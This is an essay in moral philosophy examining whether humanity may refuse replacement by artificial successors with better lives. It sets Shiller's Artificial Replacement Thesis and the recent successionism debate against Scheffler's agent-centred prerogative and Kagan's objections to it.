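# Kagan's challenge to agent-centred prerogatives and humanity's permission to refuse replacement by better AI

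## Refusing to give way to better AI: the question and its terms

Artificial replacement, in moral philosophy, is the proposal that humanity should give way to artificial beings whose lives would be better than human lives. Derek Shiller argues for it in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). Many people think that humanity may refuse. One way to defend this view is to appeal to what the philosopher Samuel Scheffler named, in 1982, the agent-centred prerogative (prerogative for short), a permission, within limits, to favour your own interests or projects over the greater overall good. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has objected since 1984 that there is no good reason for such a permission and that it would allow far more than its supporters want. Scheffler and Kagan were arguing about charity and self-sacrifice, not machines, but if Kagan is right, one of the main defences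 of humanity's refusal fails.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that match natural minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and emotion. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave human defects out of them. By defects he means ageing, disease, cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and desires that nothing could satisfy, all of which evolution left in humans because it favoured survival over well-being. Both assumptions are substantial, and Shiller concedes that artificial consciousness is perhaps the most controversial part of his argument, though he only sketches a defence of it. In this report, "successors" means the beings he imagines, who are artificial, conscious and better off than humans.

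To these assumptions he adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. (He defends it mainly by arguing that failing to benefit future generations is hard to tell apart from harming them.)

The rest of the argument starts from the fact that land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite. Human bodies use a lot of them, and feeding people has already turned a large part of the Earth's surface into farmland. If the same resources would support more successors, with better lives, then using them to raise human children produces less well-being than people could have produced. Shiller compares this choice with one facing ordinary parents, who the bioethicist Julian Savulescu held should select, from the children they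 could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon. He therefore defends the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which is that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, they should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to creating and sustaining those creatures.

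The thesis is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. Shiller does not use it to justify forcing replacement on living people, and it involves no suicide. One human generation could raise artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last until no humans remained. Because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, people would have to be able to go through this process in relative comfort. Shiller pictures the last humans having the company of one another and their artificial offspring. He would even accept a few small human communities remaining for the sake of diversity.

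He is just as careful about how strong a "should" he means. He neither affirms nor denies that replacement is an obligation, and claims only that it is "the good and decent thing for us to do". Humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on, he writes, and a right to reproductive autonomy might leave people free to choose what kind of children to have. But if replacement would be better and refusing it might still not be wrong, there must be some reason why people may turn down the better option. His passing mention of reproductive autonomy does not yet supply one.

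### Succession in the debate of 2025 and 2026

Outside philosophy journals, the view is now called successionism. Sigal Samuel, who wrote *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), attended an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor" in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, asked the audience to consider that humanity carries the flame of consciousness but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread that flame further, along with kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't humans let it? Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed, telling the meeting that AI could remain just a tool.

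Faggella's reason, like Shiller's, appeals to the value of the successors' experience. Other defenders of succession have different grounds. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants more intelligence in the universe and sees no reason to stay attached to the human form. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, said in July 2023, before the present wave, that "we should not resist succession" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). An argument from intelligence or evolution would favour successors even if their lives were miserable, so unlike Shiller's argument, it gives someone who cares about how well lives go no reason to accept succession.

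Elon Musk's position is less clear. In 2015 he disagreed with Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought that digital minds should take over. But in an October 2026 post, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and a reaction from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk's words fit that reading, but he does not quite say so.

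Of the works that reject succession outright, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) goes furthest into moral theory. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. It argues that this theory would recommend replacing humans if AIs could enjoy far more well-being from the same resources, and that people who hold it therefore should not be steering AI development. It cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better, and one in twenty because they think it will be fitter to survive. The essay mentions no survey behind either figure.

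Torres also rejects succession, but finds the label "AI successionism" too narrow. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over but reject AI successors, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. People who plan to upload their minds don't see themselves as making way for anybody. Someone can therefore refuse successors and still want humanity to change a great deal.

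A more prominent dispute, in November 2026, was about control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems, and quoted Alexandr Wang of Meta opposing any "handover" of society to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will, in a post that Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Who governs is a separate question from who exists, because humans could live indefinitely under AI rule, or stay in charge until the last of them died in comfort.

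### Some moral vocabulary

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the optimal one, meaning the one with the best outcome when everyone's interests count equally. On this view, it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at the food bank, and wrong to spend it at the food bank if you could do more good by delivering medical aid abroad. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, which describes two standing objections to consequentialism, that it demands too much of people and that it permits them too much.

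An agent-centred prerogative answers the complaint that morality demands too much. It permits you to stay at home and watch television even when going to the food bank would be better. You may still go to the food bank, because a prerogative makes the optimal act optional and never forbids it. The permission has limits, so nobody can use it to justify leaving a child to drown in a pond to keep their clothes dry.

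A restriction is a rule against a kind of act, such as harming an innocent person, that holds even when the act would have the best outcome. Restrictions answer the complaint about permitting too much. If you think it wrong to steal a rich stranger's wallet and give the cash to famine relief, you accept a restriction on theft. You can accept restrictions and still reject prerogatives. In 1930, W. D. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and held that you must produce the most good you can whenever you can do so without violating one of them.

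Restrictions often rely on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If you walk past a charity collector, you allow a harm that your money might have prevented, whereas if you take a banknote from the collector's tin, you do harm. Most people would judge the two acts very differently, even though the charity may end the day with the same sum either way. Whether they are right is disputed, and Shiller calls the distinction "highly suspect".

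The last two terms are agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone. A cyclist lying in the road with a broken leg gives every passer-by a reason to call an ambulance. An agent-relative reason depends on who you are. Your daughter's part in the school play is a reason for you to be in the audience, but not for the man next door. Prerogatives are agent-relative. If either you or two strangers must die, a prerogative allows you to save yourself. A bystander who can rescue either you or the two strangers has no such permission and must rescue the strangers. Applied to successors, this means humans could cite their own loss as a ground for refusing, but an impartial outsider with the power to decide could not cite it for them.

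### Three claims that people run together

People who reject replacement could be claiming that it would not be better, that nobody is permitted to force it on humanity, or that humanity is permitted to refuse it even though it would be better. These claims need different support, and most public debate is about the first two.

Samuel denies that replacement would be better. Value, on her account, is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans; no cosmic vantage point exists from which a world of AIs could come out ahead. That is a real difficulty for Faggella, with his talk of cosmic questions. It does less against Shiller, because successors would be someone as well, and their lives would be valuable to them. Shiller himself answers three objections, and all of them dispute the comparison between human and artificial lives:

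- Imperfection may give human life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could build in whatever amount of imperfection is good for a creature, and that humans are unlikely to have hit on the best amount by luck.
- Medicine might perfect human beings instead. He thinks it easier to start afresh than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and even a perfected human would still need a great deal of food and space.
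- Humanity adds to the diversity of the world. So would artificial beings, he answers, and probably more per unit of resources.

One can doubt these replies. But if any of the objections succeeded, humanity would need no special permission to carry on, since carrying on might then be optimal.

The claim that nobody may force replacement on humanity requires a restriction. AI Frontiers relies on this claim when it describes a small group gambling with everyone's future as undemocratic, and so does Amodei when he insists on "legitimate democratic processes". Shiller set force aside from the start and does not dispute the claim here. But the claim does not establish that humans may refuse replacement. A follower of Ross could hold that it would be wrong to drive humanity out, but that humanity must step aside voluntarily because doing so would do the most good, break no promise and kill no one.

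The remaining claim is that humanity may refuse a change it admits is for the better, and only this claim needs a prerogative. Shiller does not include it in his closing list of ways a sceptic might resist his argument. He suggests that the sceptic could deny that people can create artificial minds or recognise them, maintain that human value is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. Someone who appeals to a prerogative needs none of these objections. They can grant that successors are possible, that their lives would be better and matter fully, and that the world would be better with them in it, and still answer that the sacrifice for humans is more than morality can require. They would have to show that the sacrifice is large, since Shiller thinks it is small. They also claim only a permission to refuse, which is less than some opponents of replacement want, since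 a person moved by loyalty to their own kind may well think that giving way would be wrong.

### Four cases

The meaning of a permission to refuse depends on what refusing involves. In the making-way case, which Shiller wrote about, the successors do not yet exist, and humans refuse to reduce their own numbers to make room for them. A couple who have a human child when they could have had an artificial one are refusing in this sense. Their choice means that better lives never begin, but it leaves no existing being worse off.

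In the keeping case, the successors already exist, and humans keep resources that would do the successors more good. Shiller's point about efficiency applies equally here, although he made it about beings that don't yet exist. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe digital "super-beneficiaries", minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. AI Frontiers attacks them for a compromise in which such minds receive almost everything and humans a tiny share. If humans insisted on more than that share, this would be a case of keeping. Unlike the couple with the human child, they would be denying resources to a being that already exists.

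In the seizing case, humans destroy existing successors to gain resources for themselves. Humans can gain as much, and successors lose as much, as in the keeping case, but here humans do the harm rather than allow it. A person can want to refuse replacement without wanting permission to destroy successors for their resources.

In the displacement case, successors, or people acting for them, use force to take what humans have, and the overall outcome is the best available, so a consequentialist has to approve. A prerogative does not protect humans here, because permission to keep something does not by itself forbid anyone else to take it. Humans would need a restriction against taking it.

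The first half of Kagan's challenge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that the reasons offered for a prerogative may only restate the idea that people may favour themselves. The second half is that a reason based on what the agent would lose would support inflicting harm as well as allowing it, so whatever entitled humans to keep resources from successors would also entitle them to destroy successors for the same gain.

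## Scheffler's case for a prerogative and Kagan's reply that it gives no reason

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, lets each person give their own interests a certain amount of extra weight. He limits the amount because a prerogative without limits would be egoism. He adds no restrictions on doing what is best, so people may always do it, as in consequentialism, but they do not always have to. He therefore calls the view a hybrid.

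Scheffler's original wording of the limit is hard to follow. Kagan called it garbled in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) and reconstructed what he thought Scheffler had meant. Scheffler later stated essentially the same rule in an essay he added to the revised edition of his book, so the two agree on what they are arguing about.

### How the multiplier works

The rule lets you give your own interests up to M times as much weight as anyone else's. You may do the act you prefer unless some alternative would have a better overall outcome and would spare other people a loss, L, more than M times as great as what you would lose by choosing it, C (that is, L > M × C). For a consequentialist, M is 1. As M increases, the rule gets closer to egoism.

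Suppose you want to play football on Saturday, but your neighbour is moving house alone. If you help all day, you lose 4 units of well-being and spare your neighbour a loss of 10. A consequentialist would tell you to help, since 10 is more than 4. But if M is 3, your loss counts as 12, so you don't have to help all day. Now suppose you could also help for just an hour before the match, losing 1 unit and sparing your neighbour 6. Your loss then counts as only 3, so you have to help for at least that hour. Staying for the rest of the day would mean losing another 3 units, which count as 9, to spare your neighbour another 4, so after the hour you may either go and play or keep helping.

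You therefore have to compare the act you prefer with every better alternative, including those that demand little of you. Likewise, even if humans didn't have to die out to make way for successors, they might have to become fewer, if having fewer children would be a small sacrifice and leave room for a great many successors.

Scheffler says that the mathematical precision is artificial. He leaves open how large M should be and whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody has to make them, whatever is at stake for others. He rejects a simpler arrangement in which people would have to do what is best half the time and could do as they liked the other half. That would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, who could spend the free half torturing people.

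Consequentialists often let people look after themselves too, but for a different reason. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that each of us can provide for our own happiness better than for other people's, because we know our own wants and have more opportunities to satisfy them. If so, favouring yourself often brings about the best outcome, but you would have to stop whenever it didn't. Humans could hardly rely on this argument against successors who would get more well-being from the same resources. A prerogative doesn't depend on self-interest being efficient, so it could still protect humans in that case, if there is a good reason to believe in it.

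### From the personal point of view to a permission

Scheffler starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, because it requires them to drop even a project they have built their lives around whenever doing so would produce more good. Scheffler thinks consequentialists may have an answer. They can say that their theory is about which acts are right, not how people should think, and that the world might go better if hardly anyone believed it. People who have never heard of the theory can't feel torn between it and their own convictions. Scheffler leaves that dispute unsettled and looks for a reason for the prerogative that would hold whichever side is right.

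Scheffler's reason begins with the independence of the personal point of view. Imagine a woman who has spent ten years restoring a wooden boat, and suppose that selling it would pay for something that would do more good. An impartial observer would count her disappointment in the total and have no further interest in the boat. She cares about the boat because it is hers, and she wouldn't stop caring if she learned that selling it would do more good. People generally care about their own projects out of proportion to the weight those projects have in an impartial count, and Scheffler regards this as part of what it is to be a person.

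The next step in Scheffler's case is that a morality for persons should take account of what persons are like. There are two ways to take account of the boat owner's special concern, and a consequentialist can adopt one of them. Scheffler therefore considers it an overstatement to argue that consequentialism is mistaken because it ignores her concern.

He calls that one the maximization strategy. It counts the hardship of abandoning a project against an outcome, ranks outcomes partly by how many people can carry out their plans and how successfully, and then requires everyone to bring about the best outcome available. The boat owner would have to sell only if selling would still be best once her loss was counted. Supporters of this strategy can even say that they take projects more seriously than Scheffler does, because if she may, within limits, keep her boat even when selling it would be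 best overall, several other people may have to give up plans that mattered just as much to them.

The other way is the liberation strategy, which lets people act on their disproportionate concern, within limits, and so gives them a prerogative. It rests on the thought that the personal point of view matters for more than its effect on how well lives go. That point of view is also reflected in how people act, since they don't usually look at the world from an impartial standpoint or act from the motives of a being who did. Under the maximization strategy, the boat affects what its owner may do only through its weight in the total, and Scheffler stresses that this is so "even for the person who has the point of view". Under the liberation strategy, the boat can matter more to her decision than to anyone else's.

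Scheffler concludes only that a prerogative is a rational way of taking account of the personal point of view, given one understanding of why it matters, and a consequentialist can say the same of maximization. Scheffler does not claim that liberation is a better strategy than maximization. He doubts that there is a clear standard for deciding which of them gives more weight to the personal point of view, and he allows that the choice may come down to a person's ultimate moral attitudes.

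This is modest, but it is enough for Scheffler's main purpose, which is to show that a rationale is much easier to find for prerogatives than for restrictions. He needs a rationale for prerogatives to be available, but it doesn't have to defeat every rival.

### Kagan's objection that there is no rationale

Kagan doesn't think that Scheffler has established even the modest conclusion. (His objection that the rule would permit people to inflict harm as well as allow it is separate.) He agrees that people care especially about their own projects, and that this should affect how we judge their well-being, since giving up a project can be particularly hard. He thinks even someone who rejects consequentialism should accept that much. So there is an obvious reason for the maximization strategy's treatment of the boat owner, since selling the boat would hurt her and hurting people is bad.

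Kagan cannot find a comparable reason for liberation. People typically don't promote the overall good, and Scheffler responds by saying that morally they don't always have to. Kagan asks why that is a rational response. The reason can't be that people will favour themselves anyway and we might as well call it permissible, because that would justify egoism. The boat owner's attachment could be a kind of appeal for permission, but we still need a reason to grant the appeal, and Kagan writes that this is "surely not the mere fact that the appeal is made".

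Scheffler claims only that liberation has a rationale, not that it is the only acceptable strategy. Kagan could have answered the stronger claim by pointing to maximization. The weaker claim is still open to Kagan's objection, because a moral theory can respond to some fact about people without there being any reason to respond in that way. Kagan therefore asks Scheffler for the rationale.

Kagan also denies that a limited prerogative makes the personal point of view independent. If M is 3, the boat owner may keep her boat when selling it would help others up to three times as much as it would hurt her. If selling would help them four times as much, she has to sell, however much she still cares about the boat. Only egoism would make her point of view completely independent. Since Scheffler isn't an egoist, he needs a reason for granting some independence but not all.

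This second objection seems to me less damaging than the first.

 

Scheffler concedes that nothing in his rationale would persuade an egoist to accept limits, and replies that everyone who isn't an egoist has the same problem. Besides, if both other people's interests and your own projects matter to what you may do, one would expect a compromise that fully satisfies neither side. But this explains the limit only if your projects matter in some way that the impartial total leaves out, and Kagan wants a reason to believe that they do.

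Other readers had the same difficulty. Kang (2011), in *Taking Seriously the Challenges of Agent-Centered Morality*, finds a missing premise between the natural fact that people have their own point of view and the claim that morality should make room for it. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, quotes Stephen Darwall asking what it is for a moral theory to "reflect" the importance of personal independence. Bennett thinks Scheffler's argument makes sense if morality expresses attitudes rather than truths, because people could then choose a morality that left some room for their natural wants. Scheffler says he takes no side on that question. If Bennett is right, the argument can explain why people who share the attitude accept a prerogative, but it gives a committed consequentialist no reason to adopt that attitude.

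Kang also argues that prerogatives could defeat their own purpose. Our projects often depend on help from others, as Kang's did when strangers spent time helping a newcomer to the United States. If everyone put their own projects first, everyone's projects might go worse. This is a reason to keep M low, but not much reason to abolish the prerogative. With a moderate M, people would still have to help when doing so required little sacrifice and did others a great deal of good. The liberation strategy was also never meant to make as many projects as possible succeed.

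### Who has to give a reason?

One might object that Kagan asks the wrong side for a reason. Lichtenberg (1983), in *The Right, the All Right, and the Good*, complains that Scheffler takes a duty always to produce the best outcome as the baseline and then looks for reasons to depart from it. She finds the duty itself extraordinary and thinks it would be more sensible to ask first whether it is credible. If it isn't, people need no special reason to keep a boat, even when giving it up would produce a better outcome.

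Kagan answers this in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), as Eriksson (1991) explains in a review. Most people agree that you must rescue a drowning child if all you would lose is a dry pair of trousers. Kagan thinks the best explanation is that you always have some reason to do good. If the rescue required a greater sacrifice, the child's life would be worth just as much, and it would be odd if your reason to save the child disappeared once the sacrifice reached a certain size. More plausibly, the reason remains but something stops it from being decisive. Anyone who thinks you may then leave the child has to say what that something is.

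This puts some, but not all, of the burden back on defenders of a prerogative. You can always have a reason to do good without being obliged to act on it whenever nothing outweighs it. Consequentialists need to defend the step from reason to obligation. Scheffler tries to defend it for them, on the grounds that people care about what happens in the world and would have no use for rules of conduct if they didn't, so the rules should produce the best results that human action can achieve.

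His own answer is that rules can influence what happens only through what people do, so they must first of all make demands that it is reasonable to make of people. He finds this more appealing than the consequentialist's view, but doesn't try to settle the matter. To settle it this way, he would have to say more about what is reasonable, because a consequentialist thinks it perfectly reasonable to ask someone to give up a boat for a greater good.

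### Could people be moved to make the sacrifice?

Kagan ended his 1984 discussion of Scheffler by suggesting two ways to supply the missing reason, though he was not sure that either would work. He returned to both in *The Limits of Morality*, which attacks two beliefs of common-sense morality. *Précis of The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1991) describes these as the belief that there are limits to the sacrifices morality can require, and the belief that some acts are wrong even when they would promote the overall good. Both suggestions are attempts to defend the first belief.

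One possible repair is to say that you can have an obligation only if the reasons behind it could move you to act. People's motives come largely from their own interests and projects, so when the best act would require a great sacrifice, the thought of the overall good may not move them enough. In such cases, they would have no obligation to do what is best. This would explain why people's concern for their own projects matters to morality, which the mere fact that they have this concern does not. It needn't lead to egoism, since people can often bring themselves to make small sacrifices.

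In the book, Kagan doesn't dispute the link between obligation and motivation. As Eriksson reports, he argues that people can find the motivation even for large sacrifices. Vivid beliefs move us more than pale ones. If a man were starving in your living room, you would probably give up a good deal to feed him, but you can read about a famine in the newspaper and turn the page. Kagan considers paleness a defect in a belief, which we have reason to correct quite apart from morality. If all our beliefs were vivid, he claims, we would tend to act for the overall good, and realising this can itself motivate us to make the sacrifice now.

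Eriksson doubts both parts of the reply. If you help because you realise that a better-informed version of yourself would help, the famine victims' need isn't what directly moves you, but the original condition was about the reasons behind the obligation. Greater vividness also may not favour the overall good, because a more vivid idea of your own sacrifice might hold you back. Kagan would need a reason to think that the vivid idea of other people's interests would usually prevail, and Eriksson regards this as an empirical question about which we can only speculate.

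Nobody has met a successor, so people's ideas of what such a life would be like are bound to be pale. Someone who felt no urge to share resources with successors might feel differently after living next door to one for twenty years. That helps Kagan in the keeping case, where the successors exist and go without something. In the making-way case, people can picture only a happy being who might have existed, not a deprived neighbour. They can picture the last human school closing at least as easily, and that makes them less willing to make way. So the argument from motivation is strongest where humans decline to create successors. Even there, it shows at most that people couldn't bring themselves to make way, and it wouldn't excuse them if they could do so reluctantly.

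### The value of commitments

The other repair relies on the value of what people care about. Friendships, marriages and lifelong projects may be possible only for people who don't value them solely for their contribution to the impartial good. If these commitments are valuable, that might be a reason to allow people some moral freedom to honour them.

In the chapter *The Positive Argument*, Kagan (1989) makes two replies. The first is that an impartial count may be able to include such values. A consequentialist can agree that a world with deep friendships is better than a world without them, and can give those friendships as much weight as they deserve. Kagan says only that it is far from clear that any genuine values would be left out.

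His other reply is more troublesome because it grants that the impartial total leaves out some values. Suppose a friend is dying, and your friendship gives you a reason to sit with him that isn't counted in that total. If this reason outweighs the good you could do by working an extra shift at a hospital, it seems that you ought to stay and that going to work would be wrong. But a prerogative was supposed to leave you free to go. If the reason doesn't outweigh that good, it seems that you ought to go. So the value of commitments can give you a new duty, but it doesn't leave you free to choose.

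To escape this, a defender of the prerogative would have to explain how a reason can make it permissible to stay without making it wrong to leave. The value of friendship, however great, does not explain this by itself. An explanation isn't obviously impossible, though, and other reasons offered for a permission to do less than the best may do better.

### What attachment to humanity can justify

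Most people want humanity to continue, and many would still want this if they were certain that AI successors would live better lives. This is the kind of concern Scheffler describes, because people give it more weight than it would have from an impartial standpoint. Similarly, a couple who long for a human child don't stop wanting one when they learn that an artificial child would be happier.

On the maximization strategy, the couple's longing counts against replacement, as do the last generation's loneliness and the feeling some people would surely have that their work had lost its point once no humans would inherit it. Shiller, who asks only for a comparatively small sacrifice, has to count these harms too. If they were large enough, replacement wouldn't be the best outcome. But if replacement is still best after all of them are counted, then on this strategy the couple's attachment gives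 them no further reason to refuse.

To refuse at that point, they need a multiplier above 1, and Kagan asks why their caring should give them one. The question is harder here than with the boat, because people can be attached to their own kind for bad reasons. Scheffler accepts that morality needn't make room for every project, and gives the example of a sadist who earns a living by torturing prisoners. But Kagan points out in a footnote that the multiplier limits only how much others may lose, not what kind of project a person may pursue. Someone who loved human music and wanted there always to be people to sing it would get the same multiplier as someone who simply despised silicon minds.

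A defender of humanity could answer that the love of human music deserves protection and the contempt doesn't. Many people would agree, but this answer relies on the value of what people care about rather than on the fact that they care, so Kagan's replies about commitments apply. Perhaps an impartial count can include the value of human music. If it can't, and that value is great enough to outweigh the successors' better lives, humans may have a duty to carry on, and a couple who chose to raise an artificial child would be doing wrong. A permission to refuse would instead leave the couple free to choose either child.

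None of this proves that humans must give way. Kagan concludes only that if we remain unable to defend the belief that consequentialism demands too much, we may have to consider that the belief is mistaken. Scheffler, in his preface to the revised edition, says that consequentialists still need to give a better defence of judging everything from an impersonal standpoint. But a couple can't justify refusing a better outcome by pointing out that the other side's case is also incomplete. They can insist that everyone count what they would lose, but they still need a reason why, when they decide, their loss may count for more than an equal loss to a successor.

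## Other reasons offered for a permission to do less than the best

In 1984 Kagan reviewed Scheffler's defence of a prerogative alongside two others, and set three tests for any such defence. It should explain why you may sometimes refuse to do the optimal act. It should also explain why at other times you must do it, since otherwise it would be a defence of egoism. And it should explain why, when you may refuse, you may still make the sacrifice. For instance, you may keep your savings when they would pay for a stranger's operation, but you must phone an ambulance if he collapses in front of you. You may also choose to pay for the operation, which would be admirable.

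Kagan complains that most arguments fail at least one of these tests, which look easy to pass because they only describe what most people already believe.

### Heyd and Nagel

David Heyd's *Supererogation* (1982) gives, by Kagan's rough count, eleven arguments that some good acts go beyond duty. In one of them, Heyd holds that nobody can compare the strength of reasons to promote everyone's welfare with that of reasons to pursue their own ends. If so, neither kind can outweigh the other, and you are free to act on either. That would explain why you may pay for the operation or keep your savings. But the argument fails the second test, because it would also leave you free to ignore the man who has collapsed. The reason to save his life could not outweigh your wish to get on with your walk. Heyd himself thinks that people have some duties to help. To make room for them, he would have to say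 that the two kinds of reason become comparable once the sacrifice is small enough, and Kagan doesn't see how a change in size could have that effect.

Heyd also suggests that morality exists only to secure the minimum a society needs to survive, but a society could survive if its members never saved strangers' lives, even when doing so required no sacrifice. He also suggests that optional good deeds have a special value, perhaps because people do them out of concern rather than duty. Kagan replies that a duty to help someone doesn't stop you from helping because you care. Parents have a duty to feed their children, for example, but few do it for that reason. Finally, Heyd compares requiring people to work ceaselessly for others with punishing an innocent man to save many other lives. Kagan answers that you can be obliged to make a sacrifice even if it would be wrong for society to impose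 it on you.

Thomas Nagel's lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980) have the opposite problem. If you have a bad headache, Nagel thinks, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. If you badly want to become a first-rate pianist, you have a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether you do. Your reason to practise is therefore agent-relative. It can outweigh the agent-neutral reasons to spend the time helping others, and when it does, you may practise. But if the reasons for practising are weightier, helping instead would go against the balance of reasons, and it is hard to see how you could be free to do that. The argument passes the second test, because large enough needs would outweigh your ambition, but it fails the third. The value of commitments faced the same difficulty in the example of the dying friend.

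Kagan also asks why the pianist's ambition gives a reason only to the pianist. Nagel admits that it is "easier to believe in this distinction than to explain it". He proposes that people adopt ambitions, whereas headaches happen to them, and that an outsider can recognise the reasons an ambition creates without sharing them. Kagan finds no explanation here. It is true by definition that I do not share your ambition, but this doesn't show that your having it gives me no reason to help.

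Kagan ended the comparison by doubting whether any coherent account of reasons could pass both the second and third tests. Several later accounts are meant to pass both.

### Nine units for yourself or ten for a stranger

Suppose you can either have nine units of well-being yourself or give a stranger ten. A consequentialist would tell you to give the ten. Most people would say that you may do either, but that you must give up your nine if the stranger would gain a thousand.

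According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit explains the permission using two reasons of the same type, one to promote everyone's good and one to promote your own. Both are requiring reasons, which means you must act on each unless another reason outweighs or equals it. If such reasons had exact weights, you would hardly ever have a choice. Suppose a unit of good for you counted exactly ten times as much as a unit for a stranger. You could choose freely when the stranger stood to gain exactly ten times as much as you, but at nine times you would have to favour yourself, and at eleven times the stranger. Parfit therefore holds that the reasons have no exact relative weight. If a unit for you counted somewhere between three and twelve times as much, with no fact about where in that range, you could choose freely at nine, ten or eleven times.

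That passes the first two tests. But on those figures your nine units would count for at least twenty-seven, which is more than the stranger's ten, so it would be wrong to give the stranger the ten. Parfit could avoid this by extending the range down to one, so that you would always be permitted to do what was best overall. He would then have to explain why the vagueness stops exactly where the best outcome would otherwise become forbidden. It is also odd for the permission to depend on vagueness. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert ask whether you would lose it if the moral truth turned out to be precise.

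In the *Précis* of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Douglas Portmore ranks your options twice, first by how much moral reason you have to choose each one, and then by how much reason you have overall, including non-moral reasons such as self-interest. An act is wrong only if some alternative beats it on both rankings. Giving the stranger ten units comes first on the moral ranking, but keeping nine may come first on the overall ranking, since you have a strong reason to look after yourself. If it does, morality allows either. If the stranger stood to gain a thousand, giving would presumably come first on both rankings and you would have to give. Portmore's view therefore passes all three tests, at least as an account of what morality allows.

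Portmore also argues that non-moral reasons can limit your duties. If you freely and knowingly do wrong, you deserve blame. But he finds it very strange to blame people for something they could have done simply by responding perfectly to their reasons. He concludes that you can't have a duty to do something unless you have decisive reason, all things considered, to do it. Joshua Gert disagrees. He says that a student who cheats in her last exam because she can't face another semester at college acts wrongly but not irrationally. Portmore thinks she doesn't have sufficient reason to cheat when so little is at stake, and attributes the disagreement to conflicting intuitions.

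Even if Portmore is right about the student, his argument still requires that you have more reason overall to keep nine units than to give ten, and a consequentialist will ask why you do. Portmore doesn't offer a general theory of what people have reason to want. He relies on examples, such as a father who has more reason to want his own daughter saved than to want a stranger to save someone slightly more gifted. Many people will accept the example, but Kagan could ask the same question about it that he asked about Nagel's pianist.

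Portmore's way of passing the third test also creates a problem. If you have more reason overall to keep the nine, giving the ten is morally fine but irrational. Kagan objected in 1991 that generous acts aren't irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Portmore later replied that we should judge long sequences of acts, and that a reasonable life balances altruism and self-interest. You can volunteer at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round. But if you give up your life to save two strangers, you can't do anything later to balance it, and Portmore accepts that this sacrifice would be irrational.

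Hurka and Shubert have a simpler solution, which Hurka sets out in an entry in the same encyclopedia. They think your own good can supply a purely permissive factor, which can make an act permissible without giving you any duty to do it. Similarly, a parent's note can excuse a pupil from swimming, but she may still swim if she likes, and the note won't excuse her from a fire drill.

Suppose that, unit for unit, your permission to benefit yourself is ten times as strong as your duty to benefit strangers. Your nine units then weigh ninety against the stranger's ten, so you may keep them. You would have to give them up if the stranger stood to gain a hundred. You may always give up your nine so that the stranger gets ten, because only a permission weighs against the duty, and a permission can't make generosity wrong. This view passes all three tests with exact weights and doesn't make generous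 people irrational.

It also helps with harder cases. Muñoz (2021), in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, discusses a collapsing building in which you can do nothing, lose both arms saving one person, or lose both arms saving two. Most people think that you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save only one, since you could save both without losing anything more. This is puzzling, because saving one person is better than saving nobody. Muñoz gives the three options reasons with weights of 1, 5 and 10, and adds 10 to doing nothing for your prerogative to keep your arms. Doing nothing then has a total of 11, which the 10 for saving both doesn't outweigh, so you may do nothing. But saving both does outweigh saving one, which has 5, so saving only one is wrong. The numbers are illustrative, and the verdicts don't depend on their exact values.

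This answers Kagan's doubt about whether a coherent account could pass the tests. Kagan himself later recognised reasons with this structure, which he called "noninsistent", as Lazar notes in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019). But Lazar asks what the new category adds beyond another way to describe the permission. If you ask why you may keep the nine units, it doesn't help much to hear about a factor whose only function is to make keeping them permissible.

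### Moral autonomy

One reason to believe in such a factor might be that people need moral room to make their own choices. In 1985 Michael Slote appealed to moral autonomy, the freedom to choose from a wide range of morally permissible options. If you always had to do what was best, you would have this freedom only when two acts tied for best. Moral autonomy fits the tests quite well, because it leaves you free to make a sacrifice or refuse it, and the range of options can be wide without including leaving someone to die on the pavement.

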